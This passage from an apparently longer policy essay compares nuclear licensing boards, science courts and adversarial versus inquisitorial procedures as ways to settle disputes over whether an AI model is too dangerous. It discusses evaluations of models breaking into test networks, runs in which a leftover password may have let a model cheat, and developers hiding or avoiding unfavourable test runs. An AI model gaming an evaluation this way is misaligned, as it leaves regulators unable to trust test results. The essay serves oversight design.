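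The FDA used another board in 1983, for the contraceptive Depo-Provera, and it took well over a year to report. Neither this board's findings nor the aspartame board's were final, which probably made the procedure less attractive to both the agency and the companies.

### Nuclear licensing boards

The United States has a permanent system for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and other nuclear sites, and its Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards hear objections from people whom a licence would directly affect. According to the NRC, a board normally has one lawyer and two technical judges, such as engineers or physicists. The lawyer can handle procedural arguments while the technical judges concentrate on the evidence.

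An opponent begins by filing "contentions", which are specific objections to the application. Each must identify what is wrong with the application and give some supporting facts or expert opinion. A general claim that the reactor is dangerous isn't enough. The company and the NRC's staff can reply, and the board then decides which contentions deserve a hearing. Many cases end at this stage. In June 2025, for example, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2025) rejected new environmental contentions from groups opposed to restarting the Palisades reactor in Michigan.

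If a contention survives, both sides must disclose relevant documents, and their experts submit written testimony before the hearing. The hearing is usually public. Although the parties choose what to dispute, the judges ask most of the questions, and the NRC allows opposing lawyers to cross-examine witnesses only in some circumstances.

The losing side can ask the NRC's commissioners to review the decision, and can then go to a federal appeals court. The commissioners generally accept a board's findings of fact unless the findings are clearly wrong. In the aspartame case, by contrast, Hayes could weigh the evidence again.

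A case from Utah shows how the boards deal with a numerical threshold. In 1997, a group of power companies applied to store used nuclear fuel in Skull Valley, where F-16 fighter jets regularly flew overhead. They had to show that the chance of a serious crash was below one in a million per year. In 2003, the board put the chance of a crash at about four in a million and ruled against them. The companies then presented evidence that most crashes wouldn't break open the storage casks. After further hearings, mostly closed for security reasons, the board ruled in their favour in 2005 by two votes to one, with one of the technical judges dissenting.

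The companies got their licence in 2006, nearly nine years after applying, and never built the site. That wait was extreme, and the hearings weren't the only cause, but the case supports the common complaint that contested hearings are slow. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to streamline them. The boards' accuracy is much harder to judge, since nobody can check a one-in-a-million estimate by waiting for a crash. The judges did at least test the companies' first calculation properly and find it inadequate. The split vote also shows that appointing experts as judges doesn't settle disagreements between experts.

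### What would suit a dispute about an AI model

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether one of Anthropic's products was too dangerous to sell. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, complained that there was "no neutral way to settle it". Recent proposals mostly rely on methods other than a panel of scientists, although a panel seems like an obvious solution.

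The piece supports a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require private verifiers to monitor the most powerful models. According to the Washington Examiner, an attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous to release. An ordinary judge would then have to decide whether the verifier was right. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill under which the Department of Energy would test models before release. Lawfare published a proposal for courts inside AI companies, but these courts would interpret the rules that models follow and wouldn't decide what a model can do.

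Other projects bring scientists together to summarise the evidence. More than 100 independent experts helped to write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a large machine-learning conference take on a similar job. A judge can learn from such reports what most specialists believe about AI in general, but not whether a particular model passed a particular test.

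A panel for AI could borrow a lot from the older ones. The NRC's requirement for specific contentions would be useful, because "the test was unfair" is much harder to answer than "the tester left a password in a file". Kantrowitz's category of questions without an answer would also help. A panel asked about METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol could say that none was reliable, whereas a jury would probably feel it had to choose one.

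The NRC's rule about who may object would not suit AI well. People who live near a reactor have an obvious interest in its safety, but a model that can attack computer networks could affect almost anyone. If everyone could file contentions, a developer's competitors might use them to delay a release. Legislators could instead limit that right to regulators, the developer and a few public-interest groups.

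#### Speed

The aspartame board took eight months to decide after a three-day hearing, which would be too slow for decisions about many AI models. A permanent panel would save the time needed to choose members, and it could set short deadlines for narrow questions. Three judges could probably decide within a few weeks whether 14 runs had used a leftover password, but they would need much longer if they had to commission a new set of 40-hour tasks.

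A regulator could restrict the model while the panel worked, but every delay would then harm the developer, including delays that its opponents caused. It may be better to have the panel approve the harness and the scoring rule before anyone runs the test, so that the panel has less to decide afterwards.

A panel's findings should apply only to a named version of the model with a named set of tools. The panel could then consider new evidence without having to treat its first decision as a mistake.

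#### Secrecy

An AI panel would have to hear some evidence in private, as the Utah board did, even though Kantrowitz thought that public proceedings would keep the judges accountable. People could use a detailed public argument about how a model broke into a network to repeat the attack.

It could still publish the number of attempts, the scoring rule, its findings and any dissent. Outsiders couldn't check everything, so both sides' experts should see the full record, much as the AI Act's procedure lets a provider's outside experts read most of the file.

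#### Judges without ties to developers

The shortage of independent experts may be less severe than it seems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk. Of the 227 whose type of employer it lists, only nine worked for companies that build the most capable models, while 102 worked at universities. However, specialists who work elsewhere may still have ties to AI developers through research grants, past jobs or shares, and many people who study AI risk have never run a difficult evaluation.

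Kantrowitz's idea of using judges from neighbouring fields would help here. The two sides can supply people who know how to run the model, so the judges mainly need to be good at assessing experiments. A statistician who has worked on drug trials, a network-security engineer and a psychologist who designs exams would probably make a strong panel, even if none had worked on an AI model. The aspartame board might have benefited from a similar mix, since its members were experts on the brain and nutrition but the hardest part of the dispute was statistical.

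Each side could nominate candidates and reject those with obvious conflicts of interest. Someone other than the regulator would make the final choice, because the regulator would be a party in many of these cases. For the same reason, the regulator shouldn't be able to replace the panel's findings with its own whenever it disagrees, but it could send a finding back if it spotted an error like the wrong dates in the aspartame case. Officials would still choose the level of risk at which safeguards become necessary.

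## Experiments and models that compare the two procedures

Somebody has to collect and present the evidence, whether a judge, an official or a panel of scientists makes the decision. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have compared leaving this to a neutral investigator with leaving it to two opposing sides. The psychologists ran experiments, mostly with students and invented crimes, and the economists built mathematical models. None of this work was about AI, but several of the results depend on who holds the evidence and what it costs to get more, and both matter a great deal in a dispute about an AI model.

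### One presenter or two

The best-known experiments come from John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor. In 1972, they and Allan Lind tested whether adversarial presentation makes a biased judge fairer. According to Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, college students had to decide whether a man who used force in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard 50 short factual statements, half of them good for him and half bad. In the adversarial version, a "prosecutor" read out the bad ones and a defence lawyer read out the good ones. In the inquisitorial version, one person read all 50.

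The researchers had first biased half the students by describing a series of similar cases, most of which involved unlawful conduct. These students found the man guilty significantly more often when one person presented everything. Among the other students, the procedure made no significant difference.

Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review* of Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book suggests an explanation. People discount what a prosecutor tells them because they expect him to be partisan, but they are less critical of a presenter who seems balanced. If that is right, Commission officials may be too trusting when an expert they appointed reports 32 break-ins.

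Damaska doubts that the experiment shows much about finding the truth. The students couldn't question the statements, so they were weighing finished findings rather than evidence. There was also no right answer to compare their verdicts with, so the biased students may have been correct. A procedure that reduces wrong convictions can also increase wrong acquittals, and in an AI case a wrong acquittal leaves a dangerous model on the market. This objection seems right. The experiment shows that two presenters help people resist one particular bias, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they make verdicts more accurate.

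The inquisitorial judge in the experiment also just listened, whereas a real one reads the file beforehand and asks most of the questions. The experiment therefore left out both the main advantage of the inquisitorial method and the confirmation bias that Damaska fears in a judge who has read the file.

### How hard advocates search

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied how evidence is gathered before the hearing. In their experiment, 104 first-year law students played lawyers in another case about a tavern fight. The students bought facts with points that they believed were worth money, and each new fact cost more than the last. Half the students had to win for a client, while the others had to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible." The researchers also set the share of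 the facts each student found that favored the client at 25, 50 or 75 percent.

The partisan students searched harder than the neutral ones only when the evidence was against them. When 25 percent of the facts favoured their side, partisans bought about 26 facts on average and neutral students about 20.

The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Lind and colleagues combined them into pairs and compared what each pair had found with what the judge would have received:

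| Lawyers in the case | Judge's share of facts for one side, if the lawyers found 50% | Judge's share for that side, if they found 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | about 50% | about 25% |
| Both partisan | about 50% | about 36% |
| One partisan (for that side), one neutral | about 60% | about 33% |

Two partisan lawyers made a one-sided case look more even than it was, because the lawyer with the weaker case had searched longer and passed on almost nothing that hurt her client. Lind and colleagues see this as a safeguard, since the first facts that turn up may be unrepresentative by chance, and two neutral lawyers would pass on the error. But it also prevents a party with a truly strong case from showing how strong it is. In total, 18 to 20 different facts reached the judge in every arrangement, so the adversarial system didn't give the judge more information overall.

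The last row should concern AI regulators, because a neutral expert facing a company's lawyers is roughly the arrangement with one partisan. That arrangement tilted the evidence towards the partisan every time. When 75 percent of the facts favoured the partisan's side, 88 percent of the facts the judge received did. Officials who already suspect the company may not be very neutral, which would reduce the tilt, but only by adding a bias against the company.

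Diamond and Zeisel object that each student had only one case. A busy public lawyer who gets bad news early may drop that case and work on one she can win, rather than search harder. In an AI dispute, an authority with a few dozen engineers may likewise have to move on, while a developer defending its most important product will keep searching.

### Who knows what

In 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two co-authors published an experiment comparing how often inquisitorial and adversarial procedures uncover a hidden fact. The inquisitorial procedure uncovered it more often when only one side knew the fact, but the adversarial procedure did better when both sides had clues. A likely reason is that an opponent can ask about what the other side wants to hide only if they have some clue to it.

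Disputes about AI models include both situations. Before a release, the developer may be the only one who has run the model, so an opponent would have few clues. After it was attacked, Hugging Face had its own clues and knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did. On this evidence, cross-examination would be more useful in the Hugging Face case than in a dispute over an unreleased model's test scores.

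A single experiment is limited evidence, though. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) name only four earlier experimental works that compare how well the two systems find facts, published between 1972 and 2014. All four took the dispute as given and left out trial costs, settlement and deterrence. A procedure that finds facts very well could still be a poor choice if it costs so much that the regulator always settles.

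### Which procedure people consider fair

Thibaut and Walker also asked what participants thought of the two procedures. In one study, students took part in a simulated trial over business espionage, and both the accused and the observers preferred the adversarial procedure. Students from the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred it too when they could choose among several procedures, even though France and Germany don't use it. *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution* reports a later experiment in which 111 male undergraduates stood trial for something they knew they hadn't done. They also considered the adversarial procedure fairer.

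Another study tested features of the adversarial procedure separately. Adding a second lawyer, putting the lawyer on the client's side, and letting the client choose the lawyer each raised participants' satisfaction by the same amount. Making the judge more active had no effect on how fair the procedure seemed. So an official could probably ask most of the questions and order most of the tests without seeming unfair, as long as the company has its own expert present.

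According to Diamond and Zeisel, these studies compared caricatures of the two procedures. In real European trials, lawyers for both sides propose evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished. Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that college students represent the public. Students represent AI companies even less, since a company may care more about when a decision comes than about how fair it felt.

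Thibaut and Walker recommended adversarial procedure only for some conflicts. Their 1978 theory, which Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* revisits, separates conflicts about what is true from conflicts of interest. They recommended giving control to a neutral third party for a pure question of truth, and preferred a contest between advocates when the aim is to divide justly something both sides want. Whether a model can break into a network is a question of truth, but the developer also has a strong interest in the answer because it may have to withdraw the model. The theory therefore suggests a neutral test of the model, followed by a more adversarial argument about the consequences.

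### What taking a side does to people

The partisans discussed so far only choose which facts to show, but taking a side also changes what people believe. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that an adversarial role distorts how lawyers interpret evidence as well as how they present it.

People assigned one side of a case quickly become biased towards it. Spamann (2024) found that law students who had only just received their side already made predictions of the outcome that favoured it. An attempt to make them consider the other side didn't remove the bias. He also cites an earlier study of a student court competition, in which participants typically worked on the case for over 30 hours and were still biased at the end.

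Experts have the same problem. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* describes an experiment in which 118 experts trained for two days to score how dangerous sexual offenders are. Later, each met a lawyer and then scored the same four files. Half believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores, although nobody had asked them to.

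Experts on opposite sides of an AI case may have the same bias when they decide whether a run counts as cheating. A scoring rule written before the test would leave them less to judge. It would also help if they scored the runs without knowing which side is paying them.

Lawyers can also influence witnesses. Damaska warns that a witness who prepares with a partisan lawyer may unconsciously fill gaps in memory with what the lawyer seems to want. This is a smaller problem in AI cases, where investigators can use logs, which witness preparation doesn't change. It still matters when they need testimony, for example about why an engineer ignored an alert.

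### When a judge can learn from interested parties

The economists assume in their models that the parties are selfish, and they examine whether a judge can still learn the truth from them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave an optimistic answer in 1986. In their model, a party can hide what it knows but can't lie about it, perhaps because the documents are clear without explanation or because lying carries a heavy penalty.

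Suppose a developer knows how often its AI model breaks into a test network, and the judge knows that it knows. If the developer stays silent, a sensible judge assumes that the rate is at least fairly bad. A developer with a better rate than the judge assumes will therefore reveal it. That leaves only worse rates among the silent developers, so the judge assumes an even worse rate, and the best of the remaining developers reveals its rate too. In the end, only a developer with the worst possible rate has no reason to reveal it, so the judge learns every developer's rate.

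Drawing conclusions from a developer's silence works only if the judge is sceptical enough and knows what the developer is hiding. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition can help a less sophisticated judge, because when two well-informed parties want opposite outcomes, one usually wants to reveal what the other hides. For AI, the assumption that both parties are well informed is hard to meet. A developer may also be silent because it never ran the test.

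Hyun Song Shin's 1998 paper, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who investigates with one who listens to the parties, in a model where a party may not know the answer. Shin concludes that listening is strictly better, even if an investigating arbitrator would on average be as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from using the burden of proof well.

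A simplified example shows the mechanism. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If it is safe, the developer can prove this 80 percent of the time. If it is dangerous, the regulator can prove that 30 percent of the time. Neither side has proof in 45 percent of all cases. In 35 percent, the model is dangerous but the regulator can't prove it (0.5 × 0.7), and in 10 percent, the model is safe but the developer can't prove it (0.5 × 0.2). So when neither side has proof, the chance that the model is dangerous is 35 out of 45, or about 78 percent. A judge who rules against the developer whenever neither side has proof is therefore wrong in only 10 percent of all cases.

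If an investigator replaces the parties and discovers the truth 55 percent of the time, the average of 80 and 30, she has to guess in the other 45 percent of cases. Half of those guesses are wrong, so her error rate is 22.5 percent. The judge does better because he can put the burden of proof on the side that would probably have had the evidence.

This is a good argument for making developers prove their claims, but it requires the judge to know roughly how likely each side is to have proof. If developers could prove safety only 20 percent of the time, because it is so hard to prove that a model can't do something, a judge following the same rule would rule against the developers of many safe models. In that case, the judge should rule for the developer when neither side has proof.

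Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) studied what motivates people to look for evidence. Suppose an investigator gets credit only when her findings change a decision, and she finds evidence that would lead the regulator to restrict a model as dangerous. If she keeps looking and finds an equally good innocent explanation, the two cancel out, the regulator does nothing, and she looks as if she had found nothing. She would rather stop after the first discovery. Two opposing advocates don't have this problem, because each is rewarded for winning and so has a reason to look for evidence for one side.

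The argument is convincing if the investigator's reward depends on the decision. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by paying evaluators for a fixed set of runs and a complete record, whatever the results, but it is harder to pay them to be curious.

### An example of selective reporting

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000; final version 2001) compares the two procedures as ways of estimating a number. In the adversarial version, each party shows its most favourable evidence and the judge works from the difference between the two. In the inquisitorial version, a neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither was always better.

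The following example is the author's own and much simpler than their model. A test gives a score between 0 and 1, with every score in that range equally likely. The judge wants to know the true mean, which is 0.5. The developer wants a low answer and the regulator a high one. Each runs the test 10 times and shows the judge only the score that best suits its side, and the judge takes the midpoint of the two scores.

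With n runs, the expected lowest score is 1/(n + 1) and the expected highest is n/(n + 1). For 10 runs, these are 1/11, or about 0.091, and 10/11, or about 0.909. The expected midpoint is therefore:

(0.091 + 0.909) / 2 = 0.5

The two exaggerations cancel out. The variance, which measures how widely an estimate scatters around its expected value, is n/((n + 1)²(n + 2)) for either extreme score. For 10 runs this is 10/(121 × 12), or about 0.0069. Because the two sides run their tests independently, the variance of the midpoint is:

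(0.0069 + 0.0069) / 4 ≈ 0.0034

A single score has a variance of 1/12, so the average of a neutral investigator's 20 runs has a variance of 1/240, or about 0.0042. Two parties who each hide nine of their ten results give the judge a slightly more precise answer than a neutral investigator with the same total number of runs.

If the regulator can run only two tests, its expected highest score is 2/3, and the expected midpoint falls to (0.091 + 0.667)/2, or about 0.38. The developer gains only because it has more attempts to choose from.

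A judge who knows the number of runs can correct for this by adding the expected shortfall of 0.121. This brings the average answer back to 0.5 but doesn't make the answers more precise. The higher of two scores has a variance of about 0.056, so the variance of the midpoint is (0.056 + 0.0069)/4, or about 0.0156.

If both sides must disclose every run, the judge can average all 12. No correction is necessary, and the variance is 1/144, or about 0.0069.

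| Arrangement | Expected answer | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Each side runs 10 tests and shows its best result | 0.50 | 0.0034 |
| A neutral investigator averages 20 tests | 0.50 | 0.0042 |
| Developer runs 10, regulator runs 2, each shows its best | 0.38 | 0.0156 |
| The same, but the judge corrects for the number of runs | 0.50 | 0.0156 |
| The same, but both disclose everything and the judge averages | 0.50 | 0.0069 |

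The good result in the first row depends on assuming that all scores are equally likely, because extreme scores are very informative when the range has sharp edges. If the scores followed a bell curve instead, the midpoint's variance would be more than three times that of the 20-run average.

The correction also depends on the developer honestly reporting how many tests it ran. If it secretly runs 100 tests and claims to have run 10, its expected lowest score drops to about 0.01, and the judge's corrected answer is about 0.46 instead of 0.5. Compulsory disclosure has the same weakness, because a developer can easily leave out a run. To detect the omission, the judge would need something like the comparison of transcripts with the message board that exposed the gaps in OpenAI's records. Even full disclosure covers only tests that somebody ran, so a developer that expects a bad result from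 a stronger harness can avoid using it.

### When both sides have the same evidence

Even if both sides disclose everything, they can still argue about what it means. In Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz's *Adversarial Decision-Making* (2016), the parties share all the evidence and each offers the court an interpretation. A party that strays further from the most likely interpretation wins less often but gains more when it wins. If the court could always tell which of the two interpretations was more likely, both parties would have to offer the most likely one, because a party that exaggerated would lose to a more honest rival.

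Real courts make mistakes, so exaggeration can pay. In the model, the probability that the plaintiff wins is:

θ = P^λ / (P^λ + D^λ)

P and D measure how well each side's interpretation fits the evidence, and λ measures how well the court can tell the difference. If λ is 0, the court's decision is no better than chance.

In the dispute over the hypothetical provider Tarn, the Commission's expert could score the same 100 runs as 18, 20.9 or 32 percent. Suppose 20.9 is the best reading, but Tarn argues for 18 and the Commission for 32 before a court that must pick one of the two. Suppose also that Tarn's figure fits the evidence twice as well as the Commission's, and that λ is 1. The Commission then wins one time in three, and over many such cases the average ruling is (32 + 2 × 18)/3, or about 22.7 percent. That is above the best reading, even though the court picks Tarn's figure more often.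 Froeb and colleagues find a general bias of this kind, in favour of the party with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. The bias shrinks as the court gets better at comparing interpretations and as the evidence grows.

A neutral expert who understands scoring rules would therefore help most where the court is least able to compare them. An expert who could say that 20.9 is the best reading would also remove both sides' reason to exaggerate.

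### Which procedure suits a dispute about an AI model

The best argument for an inquisitorial procedure is that the developer usually has nearly all the evidence, especially before release. An opponent would be like the uninformed side in Block and Parker's experiment, or the regulator with two tests against ten. An authority that can demand the model and the records of all earlier runs doesn't have to guess what to ask for.

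Testing costs are another reason to use a single neutral investigator. A 40-hour task is expensive to build and run, so it makes little sense to pay for 20 runs and show the judge only two. Rival teams would also duplicate some of the work. If only a handful of groups can test the most capable models, a case with a team for each side and a neutral expert could occupy most of them.

Money can make adversarial procedure worse in another way. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the procedure achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that each party's wealth limits how much it can investigate. They were thinking of criminal defendants who can't afford a good defence, but in an AI case the government may be the side with less money.

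Still, a neutral team has little to gain from finding its own mistakes. Tarn's specialist would check all 32 successful runs for mistakes like the leftover password, because her client could lose hundreds of millions of euros. The expert who left the password there might never look. The Commission's officials may not look very hard either, since they both build the case and decide it. This is the best argument for an adversarial procedure, and adding more engineers wouldn't fully answer it.

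An opponent is also useful for testing a developer's claim that its model is harmless. If the developer reports 50 failed break-ins, an opponent has a reason to try a different approach. One real success matters more than the average result, because it proves an ability that failures can't rule out. Partisan selection is therefore less harmful under a law about what a model can do than in the example with the mean of 0.5. A regulator that shows only its best result may be showing the one that matters, provided that others can repeat it and the model didn't cheat.

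Each procedure does a different part of the work well, so a mixture seems better than either alone. A neutral team would run the main test with a harness and scoring rule that everyone knew in advance. Both sides would see every run, including the developer's earlier ones, and could then challenge the test before someone who hadn't designed it made the decision.

If there were money for 30 runs, the neutral team could use 20, and each side could choose the conditions for five of the other ten. The judge would look at those ten separately, because averaging them with the neutral team's 20 would reintroduce selective reporting. If the regulator's five runs included a break-in with a tool that any customer can buy, the neutral team could repeat that setup. If the developer's runs showed that the break-ins stopped once someone deleted a password file, the team could repeat that too.

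The regulator's side also needs an advocate in this arrangement. If only the developer has one, the evidence will probably be skewed, as it was in the 1973 experiment when one lawyer was partisan and the other neutral. The Commission could assign a few officials to argue that the model is dangerous and keep them out of the final decision. The science court would have gone further by having outside groups argue both sides.

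The mixture is slower and more expensive than a neutral test alone, so a small regulator would have to save it for close cases. Tarn's case is close because the outcome depends on the scoring rule. If the neutral team had found a success rate of 80 percent with no leftover password, five extra runs for each side would hardly be worth the delay.
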